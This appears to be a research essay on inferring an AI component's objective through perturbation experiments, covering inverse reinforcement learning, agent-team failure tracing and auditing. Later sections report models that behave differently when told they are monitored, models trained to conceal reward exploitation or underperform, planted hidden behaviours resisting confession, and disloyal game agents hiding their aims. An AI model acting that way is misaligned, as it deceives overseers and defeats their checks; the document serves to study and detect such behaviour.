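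In a three-dimensional grid with moving obstacles, disabling one module reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In a flat grid where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, disabling another module reduced up and down moves by 95%. These effects show which moves each module controls, but a module that controls up and down moves could guide an agent towards the correct key or away from it.

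Another of their experiments makes this clearer. They reversed the sign of all the module's parameters in the key task instead of disabling it. Originally, the agent's up and down moves led to 37 successes for every failure. With the module disabled, the ratio fell to 9 to 1. With the signs reversed, there were 103 failures for every success. The reversed module still controlled up and down moves, but usually sent the agent the wrong way.

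Disabling either version would presumably reduce up and down moves, so we could not use that experiment to tell which version we had. We could find out by moving the correct key from above the agent to below it and recording which way the agent goes. Moving the key changes the module's information but leaves its function intact. To rule out the sign-flipped pair, we would still have to assume that the module is reasonably competent.

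### Messages that no longer fit

Replayed messages can stop making sense once the component behaves differently. In the supplier experiment, the Reviewer wrote most of its recorded comments about drafts that recommended X. If the Analyst now recommends Y, it may receive a comment praising its choice of X. Its final choice then depends partly on how it handles this confusing comment.

The draft does not have this problem, because the Analyst writes it before the Reviewer's message arrives. It is the Analyst's first choice after the perturbation, so everything the Analyst has read is still consistent. The fall from 80% to 50% in the drafts is therefore better evidence about the Analyst's objective than the fall from 80% to 55% in the final choices.

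If we need to study the final choice, we can use messages from better-matched runs. The Analyst recommended Y in 20% of the original drafts, so the log already contains comments on drafts that recommend Y. We could replay one of these comments whenever the new draft recommends Y. The comment may not address the new test report, but it will at least be about the right supplier.

The same problem arises when an experimenter edits an agent's history but not the state of the world. Suppose an agent deleted a file by mistake, and we remove the deletion from its history. The agent would then act as if the file still existed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that to measure the total effect of such a mistake, an experimenter must either go back to before it happened or change both the history and the state of the world.

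Replayed messages must also appear to come from the right source. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers gave models the same false claim in different places. Models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared as a message from a user or tool than when it appeared as their own thought. Pasting the Reviewer's comment into the Analyst's reasoning could therefore change the Analyst's choice, even if the wording stayed the same.

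### Alone and in a group

The component may behave differently if it is taken out of the team and tested alone, though that may seem simpler. Economists face a similar problem when they study couples. A couple's total purchases may not reveal what each partner wants, so many studies use single people's choices instead and assume that living in a couple doesn't change preferences.

In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tests this assumption without needing to observe anyone marry or divorce. He first checks that a couple's purchases at different prices are consistent with an efficient compromise between two stable sets of preferences. He then replaces the husband's preferences with those revealed by a single man's purchases, and the wife's with those revealed by a single woman's. If no efficient compromise between the new preferences could explain the couple's purchases, at least one spouse's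 preferences must differ from the ones that replaced them.

One such mismatch proves little because people differ. Hubner therefore makes many swaps and checks whether the population of single people contains enough people of each type to account for the couples. He rejects the assumption in data from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

This does not show that living together changes what people want, because those who form couples may have had different preferences from the start. An AI engineer can avoid this problem by testing the same agent in both settings. The corresponding assumption for components, called the *invariance assumption*, is that a perturbation leaves every component's objective unchanged. Removing a component from its team is a large perturbation, so the assumption is less certain than when we replay its partners' messages.

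Suppose the Analyst chooses X in 80% of runs with the team but only 60% alone. It may lack information that the others would have provided, which we can test by giving it the same facts and comments as written notes. If it returns to 80%, missing information is a good explanation. If it stays at 60%, it may treat notes differently from messages, expect different consequences when it works alone, or have a different objective in a team. Replaying the messages in their usual format, as if the team were present, would help rule out the first of these three explanations.

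### Tracing failures to agents

Researchers have tested how well logs and interventions can be used to identify which agent caused a team to fail. These tests show how much we can learn by reading a log, although finding the agent that caused a failure is different from identifying an agent's objective.

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failure logs from 127 teams of language models. They call an agent's error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a log has several decisive errors, they blame the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs by reading them, without rerunning the teams.

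The researchers then asked language models to find the same errors. The best method for naming the right agent succeeded 53.5% of the time, and the best method for finding the exact step succeeded only 14.2% of the time. For automatically generated teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, random guessing would find the right step about 19% of the time. The best method found it 25.5% of the time when given the correct answer to the task, and 16.6% of the time without it.

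The labels are part of the difficulty. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and judged 14 labels uncertain, often because the team had made several separate attempts, each with its own mistake. GPT-5 agreed with the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. High agreement can also be misleading. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always blaming the last step would be right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests.

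Ma and colleagues instead tested each suspected error by changing it. Their method, DoVer, returns a run to the suspected step, edits the plan or an instruction from the agent in charge, and lets the agents continue from there. They ran each edited version three times. They counted a suspicion as confirmed if at least two runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little progress.

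| Tasks | Edited runs that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks from AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On a separate set of mathematics problems, 49% of edited runs succeeded. Many of the inconclusive results arose because an agent could not carry out the new instruction. In one case, the instruction was to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the web-browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only once. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent read PDFs, DoVer could repair three previously inconclusive cases.

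*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at one step, using the same policy, and measures how much the distribution of final outcomes changes. The paper tests this method only on artificial examples with known causes.

Canale and Soulis used interventions to test models that diagnose failures. Each model read a failed run from a simulated office and could replace one action. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than the placebo, although its lead over the other models could be due to chance. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step reduced its result by 17.1 points, so blaming the last step works much less well when a diagnosis is judged by whether it repairs the run.

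A successful repair shows that a different action would have helped, but the original agent may not have had a bad objective. In one failed run that Ma and colleagues describe, the agent in charge told the web-browsing agent to click a button that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. We could investigate the browsing agent's objective by restoring the run just before the click and replacing the missing button's name in the instruction with a real one. If the agent then clicked the right button, the invalid instruction would explain the error. We could also keep the invalid instruction and give the agent an explicit option to report that the button is missing. An agent that had clicked at random because it saw no alternative should now report the problem, while one that values appearing to make progress over accuracy might still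 click.

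## How many perturbations are needed, and how large must they be?

A single perturbation can distinguish two explanations of a component's behaviour, as when a new shortlist showed whether a selector favoured clicks or viewing time. To recover a whole objective, an experimenter usually needs several, because each situation the component can reach may have its own unknown reward. In theory, a few perturbations are often enough, but if they are small, the experimenter may need an impractical amount of data from each one.

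### Halving the possibilities

Amin and Singh need very few perturbations because they let the experimenter choose where each action leads from each state and see what the agent would do in every state. The agent always acts optimally, as in their maze. Their algorithm has two stages.

The first stage finds the states that the agent likes most and least. The experimenter sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent, in each state, either stay there or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it prefers. One experiment covers every pair, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 16 states, four experiments leave a single candidate, and another four find the worst state.

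The second stage measures the rewards of the remaining states on a scale where the worst state has a reward of 0 and the best has a reward of 1. In each remaining state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that sends it permanently to the best state with probability p and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is p per step, so the agent takes it when p is higher than the reward of its current state. The experimenter finds each state's reward by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, as with the gate's threshold, but for all the states at once. After seven experiments, every range is narrower than 0.01.

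The total for 16 states is therefore 15 experiments. For 1,024 states it is only 27, because the first stage takes ten experiments to find the best state and ten to find the worst, and the second stage still takes seven. In general, the number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

These counts are low partly because each experiment reveals the agent's choice in every state. If a component made one decision per run, a single experiment on 1,024 states would take at least 1,024 runs, and more if its choices were noisy.

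### Choosing from a limited set of environments

An experimenter can rarely decide where every action leads, so Amin and Singh also consider one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. They measure progress by the volume of reward functions that the agent's behaviour has ruled out. Their greedy method always picks the environment that would rule out the largest volume if the agent gave the least informative response possible.

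Choosing experiments greedily, without planning ahead, causes only a limited loss because an experiment never rules out more after other experiments than it would have alone. Amin and Singh prove that if the best strategy can guarantee ruling out a volume V with n experiments, the greedy method comes within ε of V after n ln(V/ε) experiments. For example, if the best strategy needs 10 experiments, the greedy method needs about 46 to rule out 99% of the same volume.

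They tested an approximate version on simulated mazes with 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could add or remove walls. The best result from any single maze had an error of more than 5 on at least one square. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had reduced the largest error to 0.27. The better of two methods that chose mazes at random had reduced it to 0.97, which the greedy method achieved with 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 is nearly as large as the smaller reward, so that random method could still have missed a rewarding square.

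Some of the volume may not be worth ruling out, because two rewards can differ without ever leading to different decisions. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead look for the environment in which the current estimate of the reward would do most harm. If T is an environment, π a policy and R a reward function that is still plausible, they choose the T that gives

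max_T min_π E_R [best possible value under R in T − value of π under R in T].

The expression in brackets is the regret from following π when the true reward is R. The experimenter averages this regret over the plausible rewards, finds the policy with the lowest average, and picks the environment where even that policy has high average regret. An impossible maze would have a lowest average regret close to zero, because no policy does well there whatever the reward. If the lowest average regret is zero in every available environment, the average of the plausible rewards already leads to optimal behaviour in all of them, and the experimenter can stop.

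In one of their examples, an agent walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding squares of lava. Watching it repeatedly in one maze would reveal only the nearest goal. After watching it in three mazes chosen by this method, the researchers could locate all three goals and most of the lava.

### When two environments are enough

As in the stag hunt, an agent that chooses partly at random reveals more about its reward function than one that always takes its best action. If the observer knows how random the agent is, two environments can be enough to identify the whole function.

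Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, first show why one environment is not enough. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability that this action leads to state s′, γ the discount factor and λ the agent's randomness. Then for any function v whatsoever, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

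produces exactly the observed policy. Here v(s) is the value of being in state s, including all future rewards. The observer can't see these values, so there is one unknown number for every state.

The unknown values matter because an agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the state it leads to. Suppose the agent's choices show that action a is worth 2 more than action b in total. If the experimenter changes the environment so that both actions lead to the same next state, any remaining advantage must come from immediate reward. If a is now worth only 0.5 more, the other 1.5 came from the difference between the states the actions originally led to.

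Two environments with the same reward function give two versions of the formula, which must agree for every state and action. With 18 states and five actions, there are 90 equations for 36 unknown values. That looks like more than enough, but some equations may repeat what others already say. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rank condition that an experimenter can check. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix, whose rank is the number of equations that are independent of each other. Two environments identify the reward function, up to a constant, exactly when

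rank = 2 × (number of states) − 1.

The missing 1 corresponds to the constant, which never affects behaviour. If the two environments are identical, the rank is only the number of states.

A simple change can be enough. In 100 random examples with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, reducing the chance of a random move from 40% to 20% worked. Changing only the discount factor also worked there, but in general this works only if the available actions lead to sufficiently different places.

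Some rewards can't be identified however many environments we observe. If part of the state changes on its own, like the weather, the agent can't influence a bonus that depends only on that part, so its behavior doesn't reveal the bonus. Rolland and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes at random. The model has 400 states, so the rank would have to be 799, but two environments gave only 552. A component that handles incoming requests may have the same problem, because its reward could be higher for some requests than for others even though it can't affect which ones arrive.

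An experimenter may still be able to predict what such an agent will do. In the investment model, any reward function that fitted the first two environments led to the right policy in a third, where productivity was much more volatile. The researchers could also identify the reward exactly after assuming it was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The unique answer depends on that assumption, as it did with the weighted sum of clicks and viewing time.

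The rank condition can also mislead when the experimenter has only estimated what each action does, because a tiny error can make a repeated equation look like a new one. The matrix's singular values help to detect this. They measure how strongly the agent's behaviour responds to different changes in the unknown values, and a value of zero means that some change has no effect. One is always zero because of the constant. If the estimates could be wrong by up to ε, Rolland and colleagues require the second smallest to be greater than

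ε × √(2 × number of actions) × (larger discount factor).

With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 0.01, this threshold is about 0.028. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also warn that two environments that identify a reward in principle may still give unstable estimates when data is limited.

### Changing the partner and changing the environment

Identifying the objective of a component with a partner takes more experiments, because the component's reward may depend on what the partner does. In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) study firms that repeatedly decide whether to enter a market, knowing that their rivals are doing the same. They distinguish changes in a rival's policy from changes in the environment, meaning the rules that determine how everyone's actions lead to the next state. If there is no restriction on how the reward depends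 on the rival's actions, an experimenter needs both kinds of change.

Changes in the rival's policy deal with the averaging problem, in which the observer sees only an average over the rival's actions. Let M be the number of states and B the number of combinations of actions that the rivals can take. To identify the reward up to a constant, the experimenter needs at least

⌈(MB − 1) / (M − 1)⌉

different policies, where the brackets mean rounding up. For M = B = 2, this is 3.

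Applying the result to a component shows where the three comes from. Suppose the component's workload is either light or heavy, and its partner either checks its work or doesn't. The component has two actions, which affect its next workload. Suppose it also receives a hidden bonus of 2 if the partner checks when the workload is light, or doesn't check when the workload is heavy. The bonus doesn't depend on the component's current action, so it can affect choices only by making one workload more attractive than the other. The table shows the bonus's average value under three partner policies.

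| Partner's chance of checking | Average bonus, light workload | Average bonus, heavy workload |
|---|---|---|
| 50% when light, 50% when heavy | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 60% when light, 40% when heavy | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 60% when light, 60% when heavy | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Under the first two policies, the component has no incentive to favour either workload, so it behaves as it would without the bonus. Under the third, it has an incentive to keep the workload light.

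A bonus of this kind consists of MB numbers, here four, one for each combination of workload and partner action. It stays hidden if its average is the same for every workload, which gives M − 1 equations for each policy. With E policies, at least MB − (M − 1)E independent kinds of bonus stay hidden. The experimenter can accept only one of these, a constant bonus. In the example, 4 − E must be at most 1, so E must be at least 3.

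Another kind of hidden reward can't be detected however many partner policies are tested. Suppose the component receives an extra reward of 10 whenever the workload is heavy, but each action carries a penalty of 9 times the probability that it will make the next workload heavy. With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 10 next time is worth 9 now, so the penalty cancels the expected gain and the component's choices don't change.

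A new environment can expose this reward. Suppose an action that makes the next workload heavy with probability 0.8 carries a penalty of 7.2 and brings a future benefit worth 7.2. If the experimenter lowers that probability to 0.5, the penalty stays at 7.2 because the component's reward function is the same, but the extra 10 is now worth only 4.5. The component will therefore choose the action less often.

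In the smallest case, the component's reward function has eight unknown numbers, one for each combination of two workloads, two actions of its own and two partner actions. Three partner policies in one environment give six independent equations, which leaves two dimensions undetermined. One is the harmless constant, and the other is the kind of reward that cancels out. Repeating the three policies in a second environment, for six conditions in total, raises the number of independent equations to seven and leaves only the constant undetermined.

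Adding partners increases the number of policies, but by much less if we can assume that the partners' effects are simple. The table applies Liu and Lin's formula to three partners with two actions each, in a system with eight states.

| How the partners may affect the component's reward | Policies needed |
|---|---|
| Only through the number of partners that act, with each adding the same amount | 3 |
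| Each partner adds its own amount | 5 |
| Any combination of actions may have its own effect | 9 |

With either of the first two assumptions, one environment can also be enough, although it may require more policies.

### Why small changes reveal little

The three policies can be very close together and still satisfy the rank condition. A partner that acts with probability 0.500, then 0.501, then 0.502 may provide enough independent equations to solve for the reward. But the component's behaviour would hardly differ across the three policies, and the experimenter would need a very large amount of data to measure the difference.

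Suppose a component gains 1 when its partner acts and loses 1 when the partner doesn't. If the partner acts half the time, the component's average payoff is zero. Raising the probability of acting to 0.6 raises the average to 0.2, but raising it to 0.51 raises the average to only 0.02. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so measuring an effect ten times smaller with the same relative precision takes about a hundred times as much data.

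Effects that depend on two partners together are much harder to measure. Suppose instead that the component gains 1 if both partners do the same thing and loses 1 if they don't. If each partner independently acts with probability 0.6, the component's average gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the probability is 0.51, the average gain is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The shift from 0.5 is one-tenth as large, but the average gain is one-hundredth as large, so measuring it requires 10,000 times as much data.

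Liu and Lin prove a general version of this rule. Let η measure how far the partners' policies spread around a common baseline, and let d be the largest number of partners whose actions jointly affect the reward. As η shrinks, the number of observations must grow at least in proportion to 1/η²ᵈ to keep the same precision. Adding environments doesn't help, nor does adding policies within the same narrow range.

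They also simulated 2,000 markets in which a firm faced one rival. The table shows the width of the confidence intervals for two parts of the firm's payoff, one that depends on the rival and one that doesn't.

| Spread of the rival's policies (η) | Part that depends on the rival | Part that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 2.69 | 0.12 |
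| 0.02 | 8.77 | 0.11 |

Reducing the spread from 0.20 to 0.02 made the first interval about 15 times wider, somewhat more than the tenfold increase in the simple example. The second interval hardly changed. A precise estimate of one part of a component's objective is therefore weak evidence that the same experiment measures another part well.

In Liu and Lin's model, rivals act independently because each has its own private information. An engineer who scripts a component's partners can coordinate their actions. If each partner acts half the time but the two match 60% of the time, the average in the second example is 0.2 instead of 0.04. The engineer would then need about one twenty-fifth as much data, provided the component knows that its partners' actions are linked.

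Large changes are therefore better for measurement, but they make the invariance assumption less likely to hold. For example, a component whose partner suddenly stops checking its work might treat the situation as a different task. The experimenter could start with moderate changes and increase them, while checking whether one objective still explains all the results.

### Too little variation in airline routes

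Liu and Lin used data on American Airlines and Southwest Airlines to show how weak naturally occurring variation can be. They wanted to know whether they could infer from the data how Southwest's presence on a route affects American's payoff from flying it. The data covered 241 routes between 2016 and 2019, with 2,204 combinations of route and quarter.

Southwest was active in 95.4% of these cases, so few of them show what American does in its absence. The researchers divided the data into six groups by period and distance, and treated Southwest's behaviour in each group as a separate policy. The measured spread was 1.24, but it fell to 0.68 after they removed the estimated effect of sampling noise. They also divided the data in four other ways, and in three of the five versions the spread was no greater than noise alone could have produced.

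The rank was 42 out of a possible 48, so the data identified some of the ways Southwest might affect American's payoff. But even the best-measured of these effects had a confidence interval 52.7 log-odds units wide, while American's behaviour varied over only 8.9 units. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, narrowing it to 8.9 units would take about (52.7/8.9)² ≈ 35 times as much data. Liu and Lin treat this figure as a rough benchmark, not as the number of extra routes needed. A model in which American ignores Southwest also fitted the data acceptably.

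Even the corrected spread of 0.68 may be too high. Long and short routes differ in ways other than Southwest's behaviour, and American's payoffs may differ between them too. The same problem would arise if an engineer compared a component's logs from two groups of users instead of changing its partner. The partner may behave differently in the two logs only because it received different requests.

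The spread depends only on how the partner behaves, so an experimenter can check it before trying to infer any objective. If the partner's choices differ between conditions by no more than chance would explain, the experimenter should use a larger perturbation before collecting more data.

### Putting agents in different groups

Replacing a partner is another way to change its policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents that may care about each other's rewards as well as their own. In a group of n agents, agent i acts to maximise

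rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' own rewards),

where rᵢ is its own reward and λᵢ its level of altruism. An agent with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly. If we see an agent help its partner in only one group, we may not be able to tell whether it cares about the partner or benefits from helping.

To agent A, replacing agent B with agent C is like changing the environment, because the same action may now lead to a different result. Villin and Dimitrakakis show that Rolland and colleagues' rank condition therefore applies here. If A is selfish and the two groups (A with B, and A with C) satisfy the condition, the experimenter can identify A's reward up to a constant. If A is altruistic, its behaviour also depends on its partners' rewards, so the experimenter needs to identify those too. This is possible if every agent appears in two groups that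 satisfy the condition.

Three groups can be enough when regrouping agents. With three agents and a task for two, the groups AB, AC and BC include each agent twice. Three can also be enough for larger groups, in the best case, if there is one extra agent. So few groups are enough partly because, in the model, each agent's own reward depends only on the state and its own action. Liu and Lin need more policies because they allow that reward to depend on the partner's action too.

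The new partner has to behave differently from the old one. If B and C are copies of the same language model with the same prompt, swapping them provides almost no new information. The result also assumes that each agent knows the others' rewards and is equally altruistic towards everyone. Finally, it assumes that the agents in each group have reached an equilibrium, so regrouped AI agents may need time to adapt.

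### Which components to perturb and which to log

In larger systems, an experimenter also has to decide where to intervene. Control engineers face this problem when they study networks of connected devices. They "excite" a point in the network by adding a known signal to it, and "measure" a point by recording its output. They do this to recover one module, their term for the relationship between one signal and another. We often need to know how a component's output affects another component before we can interpret the first one's choices, so recovering a module can help even though a module is not itself an objective.

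Shi, Cheng and Van den Hof (2021), in *Single module identifiability in linear dynamic networks with partial excitation and measurement*, give an example with three points, which we can call A, B and C. A affects C directly, and also indirectly through B. If engineers excite A and measure only A and C, they learn the total effect:

total effect of A on C = direct effect + (effect of A on B) × (effect of B on C).

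Suppose the total effect of A on C is 5. The direct effect could be 5 with nothing passing through B, or 2 with the other 3 passing through B. No amount of data from A and C alone can distinguish these cases. If the engineers also measure and excite B, they can find A's effect on B and B's effect on C. If these are 2 and 1.5, the direct effect must be 5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2.

Measuring B without exciting it may not be enough. If B's output is always exactly twice A's, B never changes unless A does, and the engineers can't tell from the log which of them caused a change in C. But Shi and colleagues show that random noise inside the network can sometimes replace a deliberate signal, even if nobody can measure the noise. In the example, B might vary a little for reasons unrelated to A. If C is 1.5 higher whenever B is 1 higher than usual for a given A, the engineers can work out B's effect on C from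 the log without exciting B.

Their analysis covers linear systems whose connections the engineers already know, so it applies to language models only by analogy. For a team of agents, it suggests logging every agent on the path between the perturbed component and the output. Extra logging could replace an extra perturbation if an intermediate agent's output varies enough on its own, for example through random sampling. This variation must not share a cause with other influences on C. If B and C both read a document that the log leaves out, the document could make them change together even if B had no effect on C. If the engineer has turned off random sampling to make the runs repeatable, B may respond to A the same way every time, and the engineer will have to perturb B as well.

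## How can a recovered objective be checked?

An objective that explains every experiment so far may still be wrong, because the explanation relies on assumptions about how the component decides and what the perturbations left unchanged. An experimenter can test the objective by using it to predict the component's choices in new conditions, and by looking for choices that contradict each other. The experimenter can also test the method on a component whose objective is already known.

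### Predicting choices in new conditions

In the earlier example, items A, B and C had click rates of 30%, 20% and 10%. Suppose a selector picks A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. It may favour clicks, with the odds of picking one item over another multiplying by about 2.7 for every ten points of advantage in click rate. Or it may have a fixed tendency to pick each item, strongest for A and weakest for C, that doesn't depend on click rates.

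Offering B and C would not distinguish the two explanations, because both make the same prediction. If the habit for A is 2.7 times as strong as the habit for B and 7.4 times as strong as the habit for C, then the habit for B is 2.7 times as strong as the habit for C. A better test changes what an option achieves. The experimenter could raise C's click rate to 40%, show the selector the new figure and offer A and C again.

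| Shortlist | Prediction if it favours clicks | Prediction if it has fixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (used for fitting) | A 73% | A 73% |
| A and C (used for fitting) | A 88% | A 88% |
| B and C | B 73% | B 73% |
| A and C, with C's click rate raised to 40% | A 27% | A 88% |

The experimenter should hold out whole kinds of perturbation when fitting the objective. Holding out a random tenth of the runs is not enough, because a table of the system's past behavior can predict further runs under the same conditions as well as any objective can.

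Some habits are harder to rule out. A selector that consistently favours the item whose first listed number is largest would also pass the last test if the prompt listed click rate first. Listing viewing time first would expose this habit. The experimenter should write down the rival habit before seeing the held-out choices, since anyone can invent one that fits them afterwards.

A correct prediction supports every objective that implies it, including the sign-flipped pair. A wrong prediction counts against the objective only if the component has had a chance to train in the new conditions.

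### Choices that no stable objective allows

Some patterns of choice, such as purchases that violate the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), are incompatible with any stable objective of the kind assumed. The simplest such pattern is a cycle, in which a component picks a over b, b over c, and c over a.

A cycle does not show what caused it. Suppose the experimenter offered the first two pairs under a normal token limit and the third under a low one. The low limit may have changed the component's objective, which would violate the invariance assumption. It may have left the objective unchanged but made the component choose badly. Or the component may never have had a stable ranking.

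Offering all three pairs under both limits helps to separate these explanations. If the component picks a over b, b over c and a over c under the normal limit, its choices there fit a ranking, and the inconsistency began when the limit changed. If its choices under the normal limit already form a cycle, the perturbation can't have caused it. The experimenter should also restore the normal limit at the end and repeat the original choices, in case the component has stored something that still affects it.

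Components that choose partly at random need a different test. Such a component might draw a new ranking from a fixed mixture each time it chooses. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in the cycle (a over b, b over c and c over a), so the frequencies of these choices can add up to at most 200%. If the component picks a over b 80% of the time, b over c 70% and c over a 60%, the total is 210%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. The experimenter would need about 240 trials of each pair to bring the margin of error on the total below ten percentage points.

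Passing such a test may be very weak evidence. A component that tossed a coin once for each of the three pairs would avoid a cycle 75% of the time. With six options and 15 pairs, it would avoid every cycle only about 2% of the time. A component that always picks the option listed first would look consistent if the experimenter always listed the options alphabetically, so the order has to vary.

Language models often fail consistency checks across conditions. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten mostly older models. Each model faced everyday dilemmas in which following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. The researchers told the models either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, each model followed the rule more often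 when told of possible monitoring, by about 5 to 50 percentage points. After allowing for noise, about a quarter of the variation in these gaps depended on the particular pairing of model and value.

The invariance assumption may still hold here, because models with large gaps often mentioned retraining as a reason to follow the rule. A model that valued sympathy in both conditions might break the rule only when doing so was unlikely to lead to retraining. Its objective would be the same in both conditions, and only the expected consequences would differ. One could test this by telling the models that someone will read their answers but never use them for training.

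Part of the gap also has a more mundane explanation. In *دراسة*, an Asharq Al-Awsat newspaper report on the same experiment, the researchers acknowledge that the presentation of the instructions and the order of the options affected some of the differences.

### Planting an objective

The most direct check is to build an objective into a system and see whether someone who doesn't know it can find it. Many of the methods in earlier sections passed an easy version of this check, in which simulated agents followed exactly the decision procedure the method assumed. The check is harder with language models, because nobody knows their decision procedure.

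In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found the objective. In a similar exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025), access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

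Games with human teams are hard to repeat because the players can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI investigator and built 56 models for it to examine. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. They planted each behaviour once through example conversations and once through documents describing it, and trained each version not to confess, again in two ways.

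The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
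| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side of a chat | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by another auditing system | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

How a behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A method that recovers one planted objective may therefore fail on the same objective planted differently. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that objectives planted by such narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge in ordinary training.

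One of the successes resembles a perturbation experiment. Some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then varied the user's company and compared the answers. With the tool that let it have the model write user messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. It rarely found the behaviour through conversation alone.

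Models adjusted to be more honest also produced false positives. They often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time checking them. Tests of a recovery method should include copies of the model with nothing planted, to measure how often the method reports an objective anyway.

These numbers measure success at a weaker task than identifying an objective. In one of the 14 behaviours, the model grows peppier as a conversation goes on, which could easily be a habit. An investigator who named it would succeed without learning what, if anything, the model was trying to achieve. All these audits also examined whole models rather than single components.

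*Even More Deception* is closer to the problem of a single component. In it, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) had eight language-model agents play Werewolf, a game in which six villagers try to identify and vote out two hidden werewolves. One villager, the Seer, can learn another player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player from attack. The researchers changed one agent's objective at a time but kept its role the same. The agent could be loyal to its team, care only about its own survival, or secretly work for the other side. They tested four models and four roles, with 30 games for each setting.

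Changing a player's objective could greatly reduce the village's win rate, which was about 71% when everyone was loyal. A self-interested villager, Seer or Doctor lowered it by about 14 points on average, although the drop was statistically significant in only a few settings. A disloyal Seer lowered it by as much as 57 points.

The other players rarely noticed the disloyal agent. The agents' private reasoning, when converted into numerical representations, formed separate clusters for the different objectives, but their public statements overlapped heavily. The votes a disloyal agent cast changed markedly, while the votes it received barely did. The researchers also asked the players twice a day whether anyone was secretly pursuing a different objective, and explained what that would mean. In every setting, more than 90% of the unchanged players' answers were no.

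An engineer who logs private actions would do better. The table shows how often the Doctor used its protection on itself.

| Doctor's objective | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 5.7% | 15.3% |
| Self-interested | 38.0% | 70.3% |
| Disloyal | 17.1% | 59.7% |

If a Qwen Doctor protects itself on one night, the odds that it is self-interested rather than loyal rise by a factor of about 6.7 (38.0/5.7). But the same observation hardly distinguishes a self-interested Gemma Doctor from a disloyal one (a factor of about 1.2). The experimenter could help separate these two with a perturbation that guarantees nobody will attack the Doctor that night. A self-interested Doctor would then no longer need to protect itself and could help its team, while a disloyal Doctor would still have a reason to leave the most likely victim unprotected.

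Fauchard and colleagues planted the objective through the prompt and didn't try such perturbations. Their experiment shows that passive observation of public behaviour fails to reveal a component's objective, but it doesn't test how well perturbation would work.

### Components that recognise a test

All of these checks assume that a component behaves in the experiment as it would in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make this assumption false. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) points out that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

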